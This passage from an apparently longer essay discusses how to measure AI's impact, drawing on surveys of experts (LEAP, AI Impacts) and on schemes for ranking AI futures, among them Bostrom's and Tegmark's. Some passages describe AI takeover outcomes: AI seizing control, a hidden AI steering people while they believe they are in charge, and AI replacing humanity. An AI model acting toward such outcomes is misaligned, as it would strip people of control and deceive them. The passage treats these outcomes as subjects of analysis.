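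Many readers underestimated how high this threshold is. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Karnofsky's colleague Muehlhauser suspected that this was partly because people who talk about a "4th industrial revolution" usually mean a much smaller change. He charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars or the later "industrial revolutions". By this standard, AI that mattered as much as computers have so far would not be transformative.

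Other people use "transformative" for much smaller changes, so *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) splits the term into three levels. All three involve change that is "practically irreversible", meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. The levels differ in how many parts of life change (breadth) and how much they change (extremity).

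Narrowly transformative AI changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think existing AI could do this through surveillance or drone swarms, if governments used it widely enough. Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did, and one sign would be a rise in productivity across the economy. Radically transformative AI also changes the basic measures of human progress as drastically as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did, or reverses trends that had seemed permanent.

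Irreversibility is a strange condition to put on size, because permanence is a good reason to worry more about a change but doesn't make the change bigger. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the QWERTY keyboard as an example of a technology that became locked in, but hardly anything would be different if we typed on another layout. If AI caused mass unemployment for twenty years and the economy then recovered fully, the change would be enormous but would not qualify for any of the three levels.

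Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also warn that AI's impact might not reach the levels in order. Radical transformation could come without a smaller transformation first to serve as a warning, so a government that waited for a clear rise in productivity before preparing for anything larger could wait too long.

### Growth rates and other measured quantities

The usual quantitative measure of AI's impact is the growth rate of the economy, which avoids arguments about historical analogies. Writers on AI often call growth "explosive" if world output rises by about 30 percent a year or more, roughly ten times its recent pace. At 30 percent a year, output doubles in less than three years, compared with about 23 years at 3 percent. Some economic models predict that automation could produce such growth, and others don't.

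A growth rate has a unit, and statisticians publish it regularly, but it often reacts late to new technology. Electricity and the computer are "general purpose technologies", meaning they have many uses and lead to further inventions across the economy. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that such technologies often raise productivity noticeably only after people have greatly improved them and invented many things to go with them. AI could therefore be on its way to level 9 while the growth figures still look ordinary.

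An impact can also fail to show up in growth figures at all. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year since the late nineteenth century, while electricity, cars and computers arrived. Electricity didn't visibly raise the long-run rate, but growth might well have slowed without it. The size of its impact is the difference between actual growth and the growth there would have been without it, which nobody can observe.

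Changes outside the economy may not appear in economic figures. A dictatorship that used AI to watch everybody might grow at the same rate as its neighbours. Other measures can give different answers. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot world GDP and war-making capacity over about four thousand years, and both rise much faster from the industrial revolution onwards. Nuclear weapons, however, barely affect GDP in peacetime but greatly increase war-making capacity.

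### Does magnitude mean what happened or what could have happened?

Silver ranks nuclear weapons above electricity, while Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone rank them below it. Silver puts the weapons at level 9 because of their expected value, as the first invention that could have destroyed humanity, though he admits that they don't obviously affect the daily life of people living under a superpower's protection. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone look at what nuclear weapons have done, which is to transform war and relations between states.

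Aaronson and Barak give nuclear power, which relies on the same physics as nuclear weapons, as their example of a technology that fizzled. Nuclear fission could therefore be judged a disappointment or one of the most important discoveries in history, depending on whether one looks at power stations or bombs, and on whether one counts a war that hasn't happened.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone judge AI and past technologies inconsistently. They define their levels for AI by its potential impact, because nobody can be sure in advance what a system will do, but they classify past technologies by their actual impact. If they judged nuclear weapons by potential too, they would have to call them radically transformative, because a full-scale nuclear war would wreck almost every measure of human progress.

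Silver's approach has its own difficulty, because a technology's level can depend on the probability of an event that hasn't happened. Suppose a technology has everyday effects at level 7 and a 1 percent chance of causing a level 10 event. If each level is ten times the one below, the level 10 event is a thousand times as large as the everyday effects, so a 1 percent chance of it adds ten times their size. The total expected impact is then eleven times that of an ordinary level 7, or just above level 8. With a 10 percent chance, it would be about level 9. Silver's 9 for nuclear weapons thus implies that they had about a one in ten chance of causing a level 10 catastrophe, or a smaller chance of something worse. People who disagree about that probability will disagree about the level, even if they agree on everything that has happened since 1945.

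A third possibility is to count impact that is already bound to happen. Mowshowitz, writing before GPT-5 came out, agreed that AI hadn't yet had as much impact as Silver's level 7 inventions. But he thought level 8 was "already baked in", because even if the models stopped improving, people would spend years finding uses for them and making them cheaper. Muehlhauser similarly claimed there was a decent chance that within a few decades AI's transformation of the world would be more or less locked in, even if it hadn't happened yet.

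When classifying scenarios, the best measure of impact is how much change actually happens. A scenario already specifies what happens, so the chance of its happening belongs in the forecast. A forecaster who puts a peaceful 2040 at level 10 because AI could have killed everyone, and who also gives a probability to the future in which AI does kill everyone, counts the same danger twice. Expected impact is more useful to a government deciding how much to spend on a danger today, because it has to prepare for things that will probably never happen.

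### Does electricity belong with the industrial revolution?

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone rank the industrial revolution above electricity because it began the self-sustaining growth that continues today. They note that electricity did not by itself change the nature of civilisation, as the agricultural revolution had, or raise measures of human well-being as sharply.

But Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "industrial revolution" to mean the whole shift to modern growth, as well as the arrival of steam and coal in Britain. Electricity is part of the shift to modern growth, so the industrial revolution in that sense has to be bigger than electricity. It would be fairer to compare electricity with the steam engine, and they concede that historians don't agree on how much the steam engine mattered on its own. They find no clear case of a single technology causing a radical transformation.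 Such transformations seem to have come from clusters of technologies, perhaps combined with other changes in society.

This matters for AI because "AI" could mean one invention or a cluster of them. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone lean towards a cluster, since the same methods produce language systems, computer vision and robots. The size of AI's impact also depends on how much credit AI should get for what it helps to invent. Suppose AI systems help physicists build a cheap fusion reactor in 2038. Under Karnofsky's definition, AI gets the credit if the systems could have done the scientific work alone. Someone who credited fusion instead might put AI at level 8 and fusion at level 9, even if they agreed with Karnofsky on every fact about 2038.

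### Could AI stop at level 9?

Mowshowitz argues that any substantial advance beyond GPT-5-level models would take AI at least into the 9s. He thinks AI that capable would probably be a superintelligence or help people build one, and a superintelligence would be at least a 10. He would even accept an 11, because a superintelligence would change the future of the universe, not only Earth's.

The crucial assumption is that AI can build better AI. Agriculture and the printing press remained at level 9 because neither could design its own replacement. If AI systems do most of the research on their successors, level 9 might not last long. But a government could forbid them from doing that research, as some politicians now want. AI could also keep improving mainly at work that a machine can check. Those improvements might be enough for level 9, for instance by speeding up drug design and engineering,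 without giving AI the judgment to run its own development.

Part of the disagreement is about what level 10 means. Silver's main example is AI taking control away from humans. For Mowshowitz, creating beings smarter than humans is enough, even if humans stay in control and get the results they hoped for. A century in which people used very capable AI and firmly controlled it could therefore be a stable level 9 for Silver and a level 10 for Mowshowitz. Many people who work on AI safety are trying to bring about this future.

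### What LEAP's forecasters expect

The largest set of forecasts on this scale comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute set up in June 2025 to survey the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel started with 339 experts. About 40 percent worked in computer science, 35 percent in policy, 15 percent in industry and 10 percent in economics. The Institute also surveys about 1,400 members of the US public and 60 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

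Respondents to the TRS question estimate the probability that AI will reach each level from 5 to 10 by the end of 2040, judged by its "net impact on human society" compared with past technologies. The date makes this mostly a question about realised impact. The word "net" is less helpful, because a respondent might subtract the harm from the good and choose a low level for an enormous change.

The examples also differ slightly from Silver's. The rise of humans is the example for level 10, the industrial revolution for level 9 and electricity for level 8. Nuclear weapons, the only one of Silver's examples that depends on what could have happened, are missing. The Institute told participants that it would never score the answers because the question is inherently subjective, and it offered ten $200 prizes for the best written explanations. Participants therefore had a financial reason to argue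 well but not to be accurate.

The Institute asked the question in the first wave, in the summer of 2025, and again in the eighth, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average probabilities in the later wave were:

| | Level 8 | Level 9 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 35% | 24% | 11% |
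| Superforecasters | 34% | 23% | 8.5% |

The Institute also compared the answers of people who took part in both waves. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. If the scale really is logarithmic, the experts' rise means an impact about 1.6 times as large, and the superforecasters' rise means one about 2.5 times as large.

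The experts seem to have become more confident that AI will be at least a technology of the century, but not much more confident that it will be bigger than that. Among those who answered both times, the share who considered level 8 most likely rose from 38 to 53 percent. Murphy and colleagues reported that experts in the first wave gave level 9 or above a 32 percent chance. By the eighth wave this had risen to 35 percent, and some of that increase could come from differences in who answered.

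Individual answers changed much more than the averages. Between the two waves, 15 percent of participants raised their expected level by more than one point, and 11 percent lowered it by more than one. Each point on the scale is a tenfold difference in impact, so about a quarter of participants changed their estimate by more than a factor of ten in nine months. Some must have changed their minds about AI, but others may have read the levels differently the second time.

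The eighth wave also asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The Institute's standard requires AI to outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the valuable non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100 and, if it did, a 25 percent chance of happening by 2039. That implies about a 20 percent chance by 2039, well below the 35 percent for level 9 or above by 2040. The comparison is rough because the first figure is based on medians and the second is an average, but it suggests that a good number of experts think AI could be a technology of the millennium without being AGI in this sense, as Karnofsky's definition allows.

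The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the next wave, which covered catastrophes, cybercrime and authoritarian government. The wave after that covered AI's benefits. The Institute plans to repeat its recurring questions once a year, so the next TRS results may not come until 2027.

Averages of levels can also mislead, because on a logarithmic scale they give little weight to the extremes. If level 8 is one unit of impact, level 9 is 10 units and level 10 is 100. The experts' probabilities then give an expected impact of about 0.35 + 2.4 + 11, or nearly 14 units, and four-fifths of it comes from the 11 percent chance of level 10. If the experts moved 6 of those 11 percentage points to level 8, their average level would fall by only 0.12, but the expected impact would fall by more than 40 percent.

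## What makes an AI future good or bad

To call an AI future good or bad, a person has to choose whose gains and losses to count, how to measure them and how long to wait before judging. Most people make these choices without stating them. Two forecasters can therefore agree on everything that will happen by 2040 and still disagree about whether it is good.

### One economy, several verdicts

In a hypothetical country of 100 people, ten live on benefits of 10 a year each, 80 are workers who earn 50 each, and ten own companies and receive 190 each. AI then doubles the country's total income from 6,000 to 12,000. Machines now do much of the work, so workers' pay falls to 40. The owners receive 865 each, and the government raises benefits to 15. It is arithmetically possible for wages to fall while total income doubles, but whether they really would is a question for economic models.

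| Standard | Change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average income | 60 to 120 | Very good |
| Income of the person in the middle | 50 to 40 | Bad |
| Income of the poorest | 10 to 15 | Good |
| Welfare, if extra money is worth half as much to someone twice as rich | Same as a 1.4% rise for everyone | Barely good |
| Welfare, if extra money is worth a quarter as much to someone twice as rich | Same as a 1% fall for everyone | Slightly bad |

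Someone who cares about the total will call this one of the best things that ever happened to the country, but 80 of its 100 people are poorer and could vote to reverse it. Both welfare standards assume that money matters less to people who already have a lot, but they give opposite answers because they differ on how much less.

Whether the change is good also depends on where the owners live. If the ten owners live abroad, the income of the other 90 people falls 18 percent, from 4,100 to 3,350. The change is then bad for the country even by total income, though still very good for the world.

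Whether an AI future is good or bad for workers also depends on the period considered. Suppose workers' pay falls from 50 a year to 40, stays there for 15 years, and then jumps to 80. After ten years, each worker has lost 100. After 20 years the gains have exactly made up for the losses, and after 40 years the workers are far ahead. A worker who retires in year 15 gets none of the gains, while a child born in year 1 gets only the gains. An AI future can therefore be good for workers as a class in the long run but bad for many of the people who were working when AI arrived.

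### What income leaves out

Suppose the government of this country also starts using AI to read everyone's messages and jail its critics. Every number in the table stays the same. For people who treat freedom as one good among several, enough extra income could make up for losing some of it. Barak treats freedom more like a requirement, rejecting rule by AI or an unelected few however rich everyone is.

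Expected average income is a poor measure of the risk that everyone dies. If AI doubles the country's income but also brings a 1 percent chance that all 100 people die, the risk lowers expected average income only from 120 to 118.8, which is still almost twice what it would be without AI. Many people would refuse the gamble anyway, because the extra money would be no use to them if they died.

How bad human extinction would be depends on whether future people count. Extinction would kill about eight billion people and prevent all later generations from being born. Someone who cares about those generations will think extinction far worse than a disaster that killed nearly everyone but let humanity recover, while someone who thinks that people who never exist can't lose anything will see the two as much closer.

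The welfare of AI systems might count as well. If the AI tools in Aaronson and Barak's Futurama scenario turned out to be sentient, billions of copies could be suffering while humans prospered, and the label "Futurama" would still be correct for the humans.

### The five-point scale

Most surveys of AI researchers let respondents decide what counts as good or bad. They usually ask respondents to divide a probability of 100 percent among five outcomes: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad and extremely bad.

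In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about HLMI, which they defined as AI that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked researchers to rate the same five outcomes in a series of surveys since 2016, using a stricter definition of HLMI that covers every task.

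AI Impacts tells survey respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, then asks about its overall impact on humanity in the long run. The answers are therefore conditional forecasts. The question covers only effects on humanity, not on AI systems, and respondents must decide for themselves how to measure the impact and how to weigh gains for some people against losses for others.

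"More or less neutral" is also ambiguous. A researcher might choose it because they expect HLMI to change little, or because they expect enormous gains and losses that roughly cancel out. As in Aaronson and Barak's tree, there is no separate category for a huge change with mixed results.

Surveys have changed how they describe the worst outcomes. Müller and Bostrom explained "extremely bad" as existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. The newer AI Impacts wording gives human extinction as an example. This change could raise or lower the figure for extremely bad outcomes. A researcher who reads only "human extinction" might put a permanent world dictatorship under "on balance bad", which would lower the figure. But because extinction is just an example, another researcher might include a war that killed a billion people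 and from which humanity recovered, which Müller and Bostrom's wording excludes. Many respondents in 2012 had probably never met the term "existential catastrophe" and may have taken it to mean any very large disaster.

Comparing the two surveys can't settle the matter, because the definition of HLMI and the respondents also changed. Comparing answers within a single survey gives better evidence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, using both the five-point scale and a direct question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humans. Respondents gave extremely bad outcomes an average probability of 9 percent on the scale, and their average answer to the most general version of the direct question was 16.2 percent.

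The scale should have produced the higher number, because extinction and permanent disempowerment should both count as extremely bad, and the scale also assumes that HLMI arrives. Some researchers may leave out disempowerment when the only example they see is extinction. People may also give a danger a higher probability when they consider it alone than when they have to divide 100 percent among five outcomes. Grace and colleagues point instead to the medians, which were 5 percent on the scale and 5 or 10 percent on the direct questions. They suggest that most of the "extremely bad" answers refer to extinction or something similar. That may be right for the typical respondent, but it doesn't explain the gap between the averages.

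Other evidence shows that these numbers depend on the question. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) mentions a separate survey in which a similar question produced a median of 2 percent instead of 5. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Graduates who first saw the odds of some very unlikely events gave much lower numbers. AI researchers are more used to probabilities and might be less easily swayed, but relying on the difference between 5 and 10 percent would be unwise.

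### Why a single optimism score misleads

Combining the five probabilities into one number can hide the chance of an extremely bad outcome. Suppose the outcomes are given values from +2 for extremely good to −2 for extremely bad. A researcher who is certain that the outcome will be on balance good has a score of 1. A colleague who gives a 70 percent chance to an extremely good outcome, 10 percent to a neutral one and 20 percent to an extremely bad one has the same score, since 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.

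Both have a score of 1, so they count as equally optimistic, but he thinks there is a one in five chance of something like human extinction and she thinks there is none. He therefore has a much stronger reason than she does to support research on making AI safe. The score also depends on the value assigned to each outcome. If extinction is rated −20 instead of −2, his score drops to −2.6, while hers is still 1.

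In the 2023 survey, 68.3 percent of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48.4 percent, or a third of all respondents, still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Similarly, 58.6 percent of the net pessimists, who thought bad outcomes more likely, gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Of all respondents, 64 percent gave some probability to both extremes.

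A poll that lets people choose only one outcome loses the same information. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an online survey of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in October 2026. 48.5 percent expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be very or fairly good, 19.4 percent expected it to be somewhat negative and 9.7 percent extremely negative. The last figure includes only people who think an extremely negative effect is the most likely result, so we can't tell from it how many others think it has a 20 percent chance. When Cybernews asked whether a self-improving AI could be a major risk to humanity within five years, 63.7 percent found this very or somewhat plausible. At least some of them must also have expected a good outcome, because 63.7 and 48.5 percent add up to more than 100.

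The average answer can also change while the median stays the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the average probability of an extremely bad outcome in the AI Impacts surveys fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of researchers who gave it at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent. The median was 5 percent in both years, as it had been in 2016. The median alone doesn't show that the most worried part of the field became smaller or less worried.

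### The latest AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the next round of the survey, which took place in December 2024. The results came out in September 2026 and are the latest in the series, but respondents answered before any of the models or hacking incidents of the past two years.

According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), respondents put the average chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 18.3 percent. The median was 10 percent, double the figure a year earlier. These figures come from the direct question, so they are comparable to the 2023 average of 16.2 percent, not to the 9 percent from the five-point scale.

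The doubling of the median overstates the change. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a rising median is likely to jump straight from 5 to 10 percent. Across all three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers gave at least 10 percent in 2024, barely enough to put the median there. In 2023 the share was between 41 and 51 percent, depending on the version. Researchers probably did become more worried, but the rise of about two percentage points in the average is a better measure of how much.

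AI Impacts also asked researchers how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next 30 years. In 2024, 83 percent thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77 percent said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69 and 72 percent had that level of concern about each of three other scenarios, which were dangerous groups gaining powerful tools, authoritarian control of populations, and growing inequality. Only 46 percent had it about a very powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

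These scenarios are bad by different standards, and the list doesn't show which harms researchers think would be worst. Grace and colleagues admit, about the same question in 2023, that people might call a scenario concerning because it would be terrible, because it is likely, or both. A researcher could worry more about deepfakes, which already exist, than about extinction, and still think extinction would be far worse.

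Researchers' views on risk also do not translate directly into views on policy. When AI Impacts asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one. The share who wanted much slower progress had risen from 5 to 9 percent.

### A positive effect with worse relationships

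In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Among the experts, 57.5 percent expected a somewhat or very positive effect, compared with 69.8 percent of the superforecasters and 42.0 percent of the public. This question is narrower than the AI Impacts question about humanity in the long run, so someone could consistently expect AI to be good for Americans until 2046 and disastrous for everyone later.

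The Institute also asked whether AI will make people better or worse at four things, including solving problems and forming meaningful relationships. The answers were:

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive overall effect on the US | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| Worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

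At least 26 percent of the experts must expect both a positive effect overall and worse relationships, because the two shares add up to 126 percent. They may think that gains in medicine, income or knowledge will outweigh the damage to friendships and families, but the overall figure doesn't show how they compared the two. A person who considers relationships the most important part of a good life could accept all of the experts' predictions about specific effects and still conclude that the overall effect will be bad.

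Experts and the public nearly agree about relationships, so most of their disagreement about AI's overall effect must come from elsewhere. Some of it may come from their views on how AI will affect people's ability to make difficult decisions. Among experts, 58.3 percent expect AI to improve this ability, compared with 36.9 percent of the public, and 39 percent of the public expect people to get worse at it. The experts may know more about how useful AI can be, or they may be picturing users like themselves, who know when to distrust it.

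The public's optimism also varies greatly between surveys. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey that asked about the same country and period. It found that 56 percent of AI experts expected a positive effect, almost the same as in LEAP, but only 17 percent of US adults did. The American public is unlikely to have become two and a half times as optimistic in about a year while experts' views hardly changed. Members of LEAP's public panel answer questions about AI every month, which probably makes them more familiar with it than the average American. Differences in the answer options could also matter, since people with mixed feelings will avoid "positive" if there is a comfortable middle option.

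### Who answers the question

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25 percent and the average 34 percent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent. Among the researchers in the AI Impacts survey, the median was 10 percent and the average 18.3 percent.

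Unlike the AI Impacts question, the summit's question covered every cause of catastrophe, including nuclear war, which would raise the answers. It also stopped at 2100, which would lower them, while the AI Impacts question had no deadline. These differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. People who think the danger is tiny rarely make a career of preventing it, so they are rarely invited to such a summit. One critic of the summit survey complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, and had given them essays promoting some of those ideas before the poll. The organisers accepted that the group was selected but thought the essays had less influence than he supposed.

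The summit's 25 percent risk estimate partly reflects who becomes an AI safety leader, just as a survey of people who run AI companies would probably overrepresent those who think the technology is worth building. The estimate could still be right, since people who have studied a danger for years may understand it better than people who haven't.

AI Impacts tries to avoid this problem by writing to everyone it can reach who has published at six leading AI venues and by not mentioning risk in the invitation. According to its *FAQ*, it paid respondents $50 each in 2023, and 15 percent of those it contacted took part. The best evidence that worried people didn't distort the result is that researchers who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole group.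 Women answered at about two-thirds of the usual rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also answered less often, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

The response rate fell to 10 percent in the 2024 survey, and Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. These researchers know the newest systems best, but they also have the most money at stake.

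The summit's attendees were a close-knit group, but they did not agree on what they were estimating. One put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, and added that a future without human control might still have value. Another took disempowerment to mean that few or none of our values would survive. A third didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans like us were around. Combining these answers gives a probability of losing control, which is different from the probability that the future will be bad.

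## Classifying the best and worst outcomes

"Extremely bad" can mean human extinction, a permanent dictatorship or, in some people's view, a comfortable life under machines that nobody can switch off. Philosophers have divided the best and worst outcomes into narrower categories, and their schemes classify some of the most important cases differently.

### Bostrom's grid and four kinds of catastrophe

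In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by scope (how many people are in danger) and intensity (how badly each would suffer). He called a risk endurable if its victims could recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if it would kill them or irreversibly cripple their lives.

| | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | Death or a life sentence |
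| Local | A national recession | Genocide |
| Global | A world war with conventional weapons | Existential catastrophe |

Endurable risks can still be horrific. Bostrom counts a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as endurable for humanity, though terminal for the peoples it persecuted. He considers the probability of a risk separately.

An existential catastrophe is the global, terminal case. Bostrom divided it into four kinds, which he called bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In a 2013 paper he reworked them under plainer names:

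- **Extinction.** A disaster wipes out intelligent life, by accident or on purpose. In one of Bostrom's examples, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator.
- **Permanent stagnation.** Human life continues, but humanity never develops into what Bostrom calls posthumanity, a society of beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives.
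- **Flawed realisation.** Humanity reaches that stage, but only in a narrow form that leaves out most of what is possible and desirable.
- **Subsequent ruination.** An advanced civilisation arises and later loses, for good, what made it valuable.

Three of these four kinds compare the future with what humanity could have become. A world of ten billion healthy, free and contented people who never became posthuman would count as permanent stagnation. AI-Fizzle might also count if it lasted forever, though Aaronson and Barak describe it as a mild disappointment. Someone who thinks ordinary human lives are good enough has no reason to call either future a catastrophe.

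### Existential hope

Bostrom's definition also requires the loss to be permanent, which makes it hard to classify cases where recovery is unlikely but possible. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) gives the example of a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escape. This seems to be an existential catastrophe, but if humanity later escapes and recovers, it seems odd to say that it was one.

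They propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, which is the average value of possible futures, weighted by probability. Suppose the expected value is 80 before the regime takes over, and the regime leaves a 5 percent chance of getting back to 80. The expected value falls to 4, which is a catastrophe. If the chance of escape then disappears, the expected value falls to 0, which is another catastrophe, even though the loss is much smaller.

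If humanity escapes instead, the expected value jumps from 4 back to 80. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, after Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale, and they call the chance of one existential hope. They think the origin of life was probably an example, because the Earth's prospects may have become much better once life existed.

This definition classifies events, so one history can contain both a catastrophe and a eucatastrophe. It also depends on probabilities that people may dispute. The alternative is to judge events by what they actually lead to, but Greaves (2023) describes a problem with this in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. If helping a stranger across the road unforeseeably led to a permanent dictatorship a century later, then helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. People living under a new AI-backed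 dictatorship also couldn't be certain that it was a catastrophe, since it might still collapse.

### How good is a good future?

Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, argue that a future without a catastrophe could still fall far short of the best one. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) uses a scale on which extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is worth 1. A future worth 0.5 is as good as a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction. A future worth more than 0.5 is "mostly great".

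Moorhouse and MacAskill then describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people who are free to live as they like, with no war and almost no suffering. Most people would put it near 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it could be worth much less because of flaws its inhabitants might never notice. For example, it might treat digital minds as property or have far fewer people than would be ideal. They point out that most people since the agricultural revolution have lived in societies with grave injustices, such as slavery, that were often not obvious at the time, even to the victims.

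One model treats the value of a future as the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. A future that scores 1 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth has an average score of 0.82 but a value of only 0.1. If there are five factors and each score is random, the 99.9th percentile future is worth about 0.48 and the 75th percentile future is worth 0.034. Fewer than 2% of futures reach 0.24, half the value of the 99.9th percentile future.

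The result depends on multiplying the five factors. If they were added instead, one bad score could reduce the value by at most a fifth. The result also assumes that the factors are independent, but a society wise enough to get one right would probably do better on the others. If all five scores always moved together, about 13% of futures would reach half the value of the best, so a mostly great future would still be unlikely, but much less so than if the factors were independent.

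The value of the common-sense utopia also depends on one's moral theory. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If value levels off as a civilisation grows, the common-sense utopia might be worth 0.8 on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrations, a person divides her belief equally among three theories, which value this utopia at 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8. The average is about 0.53, so she should give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 54 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 46 percent chance of extinction.

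Many people would take that as a reason to reject the method. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view is not intuitively obvious, and they show that other ways of averaging moral theories can reverse which gamble looks best. A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against picturing low-scoring futures as barren or neutral. Our own world without its harm and pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible, but it would be wonderful to live in.

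The middle of the scale matters for policy. Under Bostrom's proposed Maxipok rule, people who want to do the most good should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of a 2026 paper by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, gives the counterexample of a world government that could cut the risk of extinction from 1 percent to zero, but would lock in authoritarian rule and make every surviving future 5 percent less valuable. Maxipok favours the world government, but if a surviving future without it is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the world government and 0.95 with it.

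The rule would make sense if nearly every future were either close to worthless or close to the best. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this, because different groups will probably control different shares of the world's resources, and some will use them much better than others. The future's total value could then be anywhere in between, including the mixed region that Malcolm S found missing from the five worlds. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) concludes that improving the futures in which humanity survives is about as high a priority as making survival more likely, though probably harder to make progress on.

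### Tegmark's twelve outcomes

The physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve long-run outcomes in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). They differ mainly in who is in control:

| In control | Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Benevolent dictator | An AI openly runs society under strict rules, and most people approve |
| AI | Protector god | A hidden AI makes people happy while letting them feel in charge |
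| AI | Gatekeeper | An AI interferes only to stop anyone from building another superintelligence |
| AI | Zookeeper | An AI keeps some humans alive, and they are miserable |
| AI | Conquerors | AI gets rid of humanity |
| AI | Descendants | AIs gradually replace humans, who see them as worthy heirs |
| Humans | Enslaved god | People confine a superintelligence and use what it invents, for good or ill |
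| Humans | Egalitarian utopia | People share abundance without private property |
| Humans | 1984 | A surveillance state bans research that could lead to superintelligence |
| Humans | Reversion | Humanity returns to a pre-industrial way of life |
| No single group | Libertarian utopia | Humans and machines live side by side under property rights |
| Nobody | Self-destruction | Humanity wipes itself out before building a superintelligence |

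Almost everyone would prefer the protector god to the zookeeper, because people under the protector god are happier and feel freer. Ranking the benevolent dictator against reversion is harder because it requires deciding how much comfort is worth giving up for self-rule. The enslaved god has no fixed rank, since its value depends on what the people in charge do with their power and on whether the AI suffers in captivity.

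Three of the outcomes end with no humans, yet they may differ greatly in value. Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction a value of 0 only if no morally valuable successor replaces humanity. Greaves, like Grosof, doesn't think AI replacing humans has to be a catastrophe, provided the AIs are intelligent and sentient. By that standard, Tegmark's conquerors could leave a better world than reversion would. Most people would still think the conquest was a terrible wrong, but a scale that ranks only outcomes gives no weight to how they came about.

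### Is extinction the bottom of the scale?

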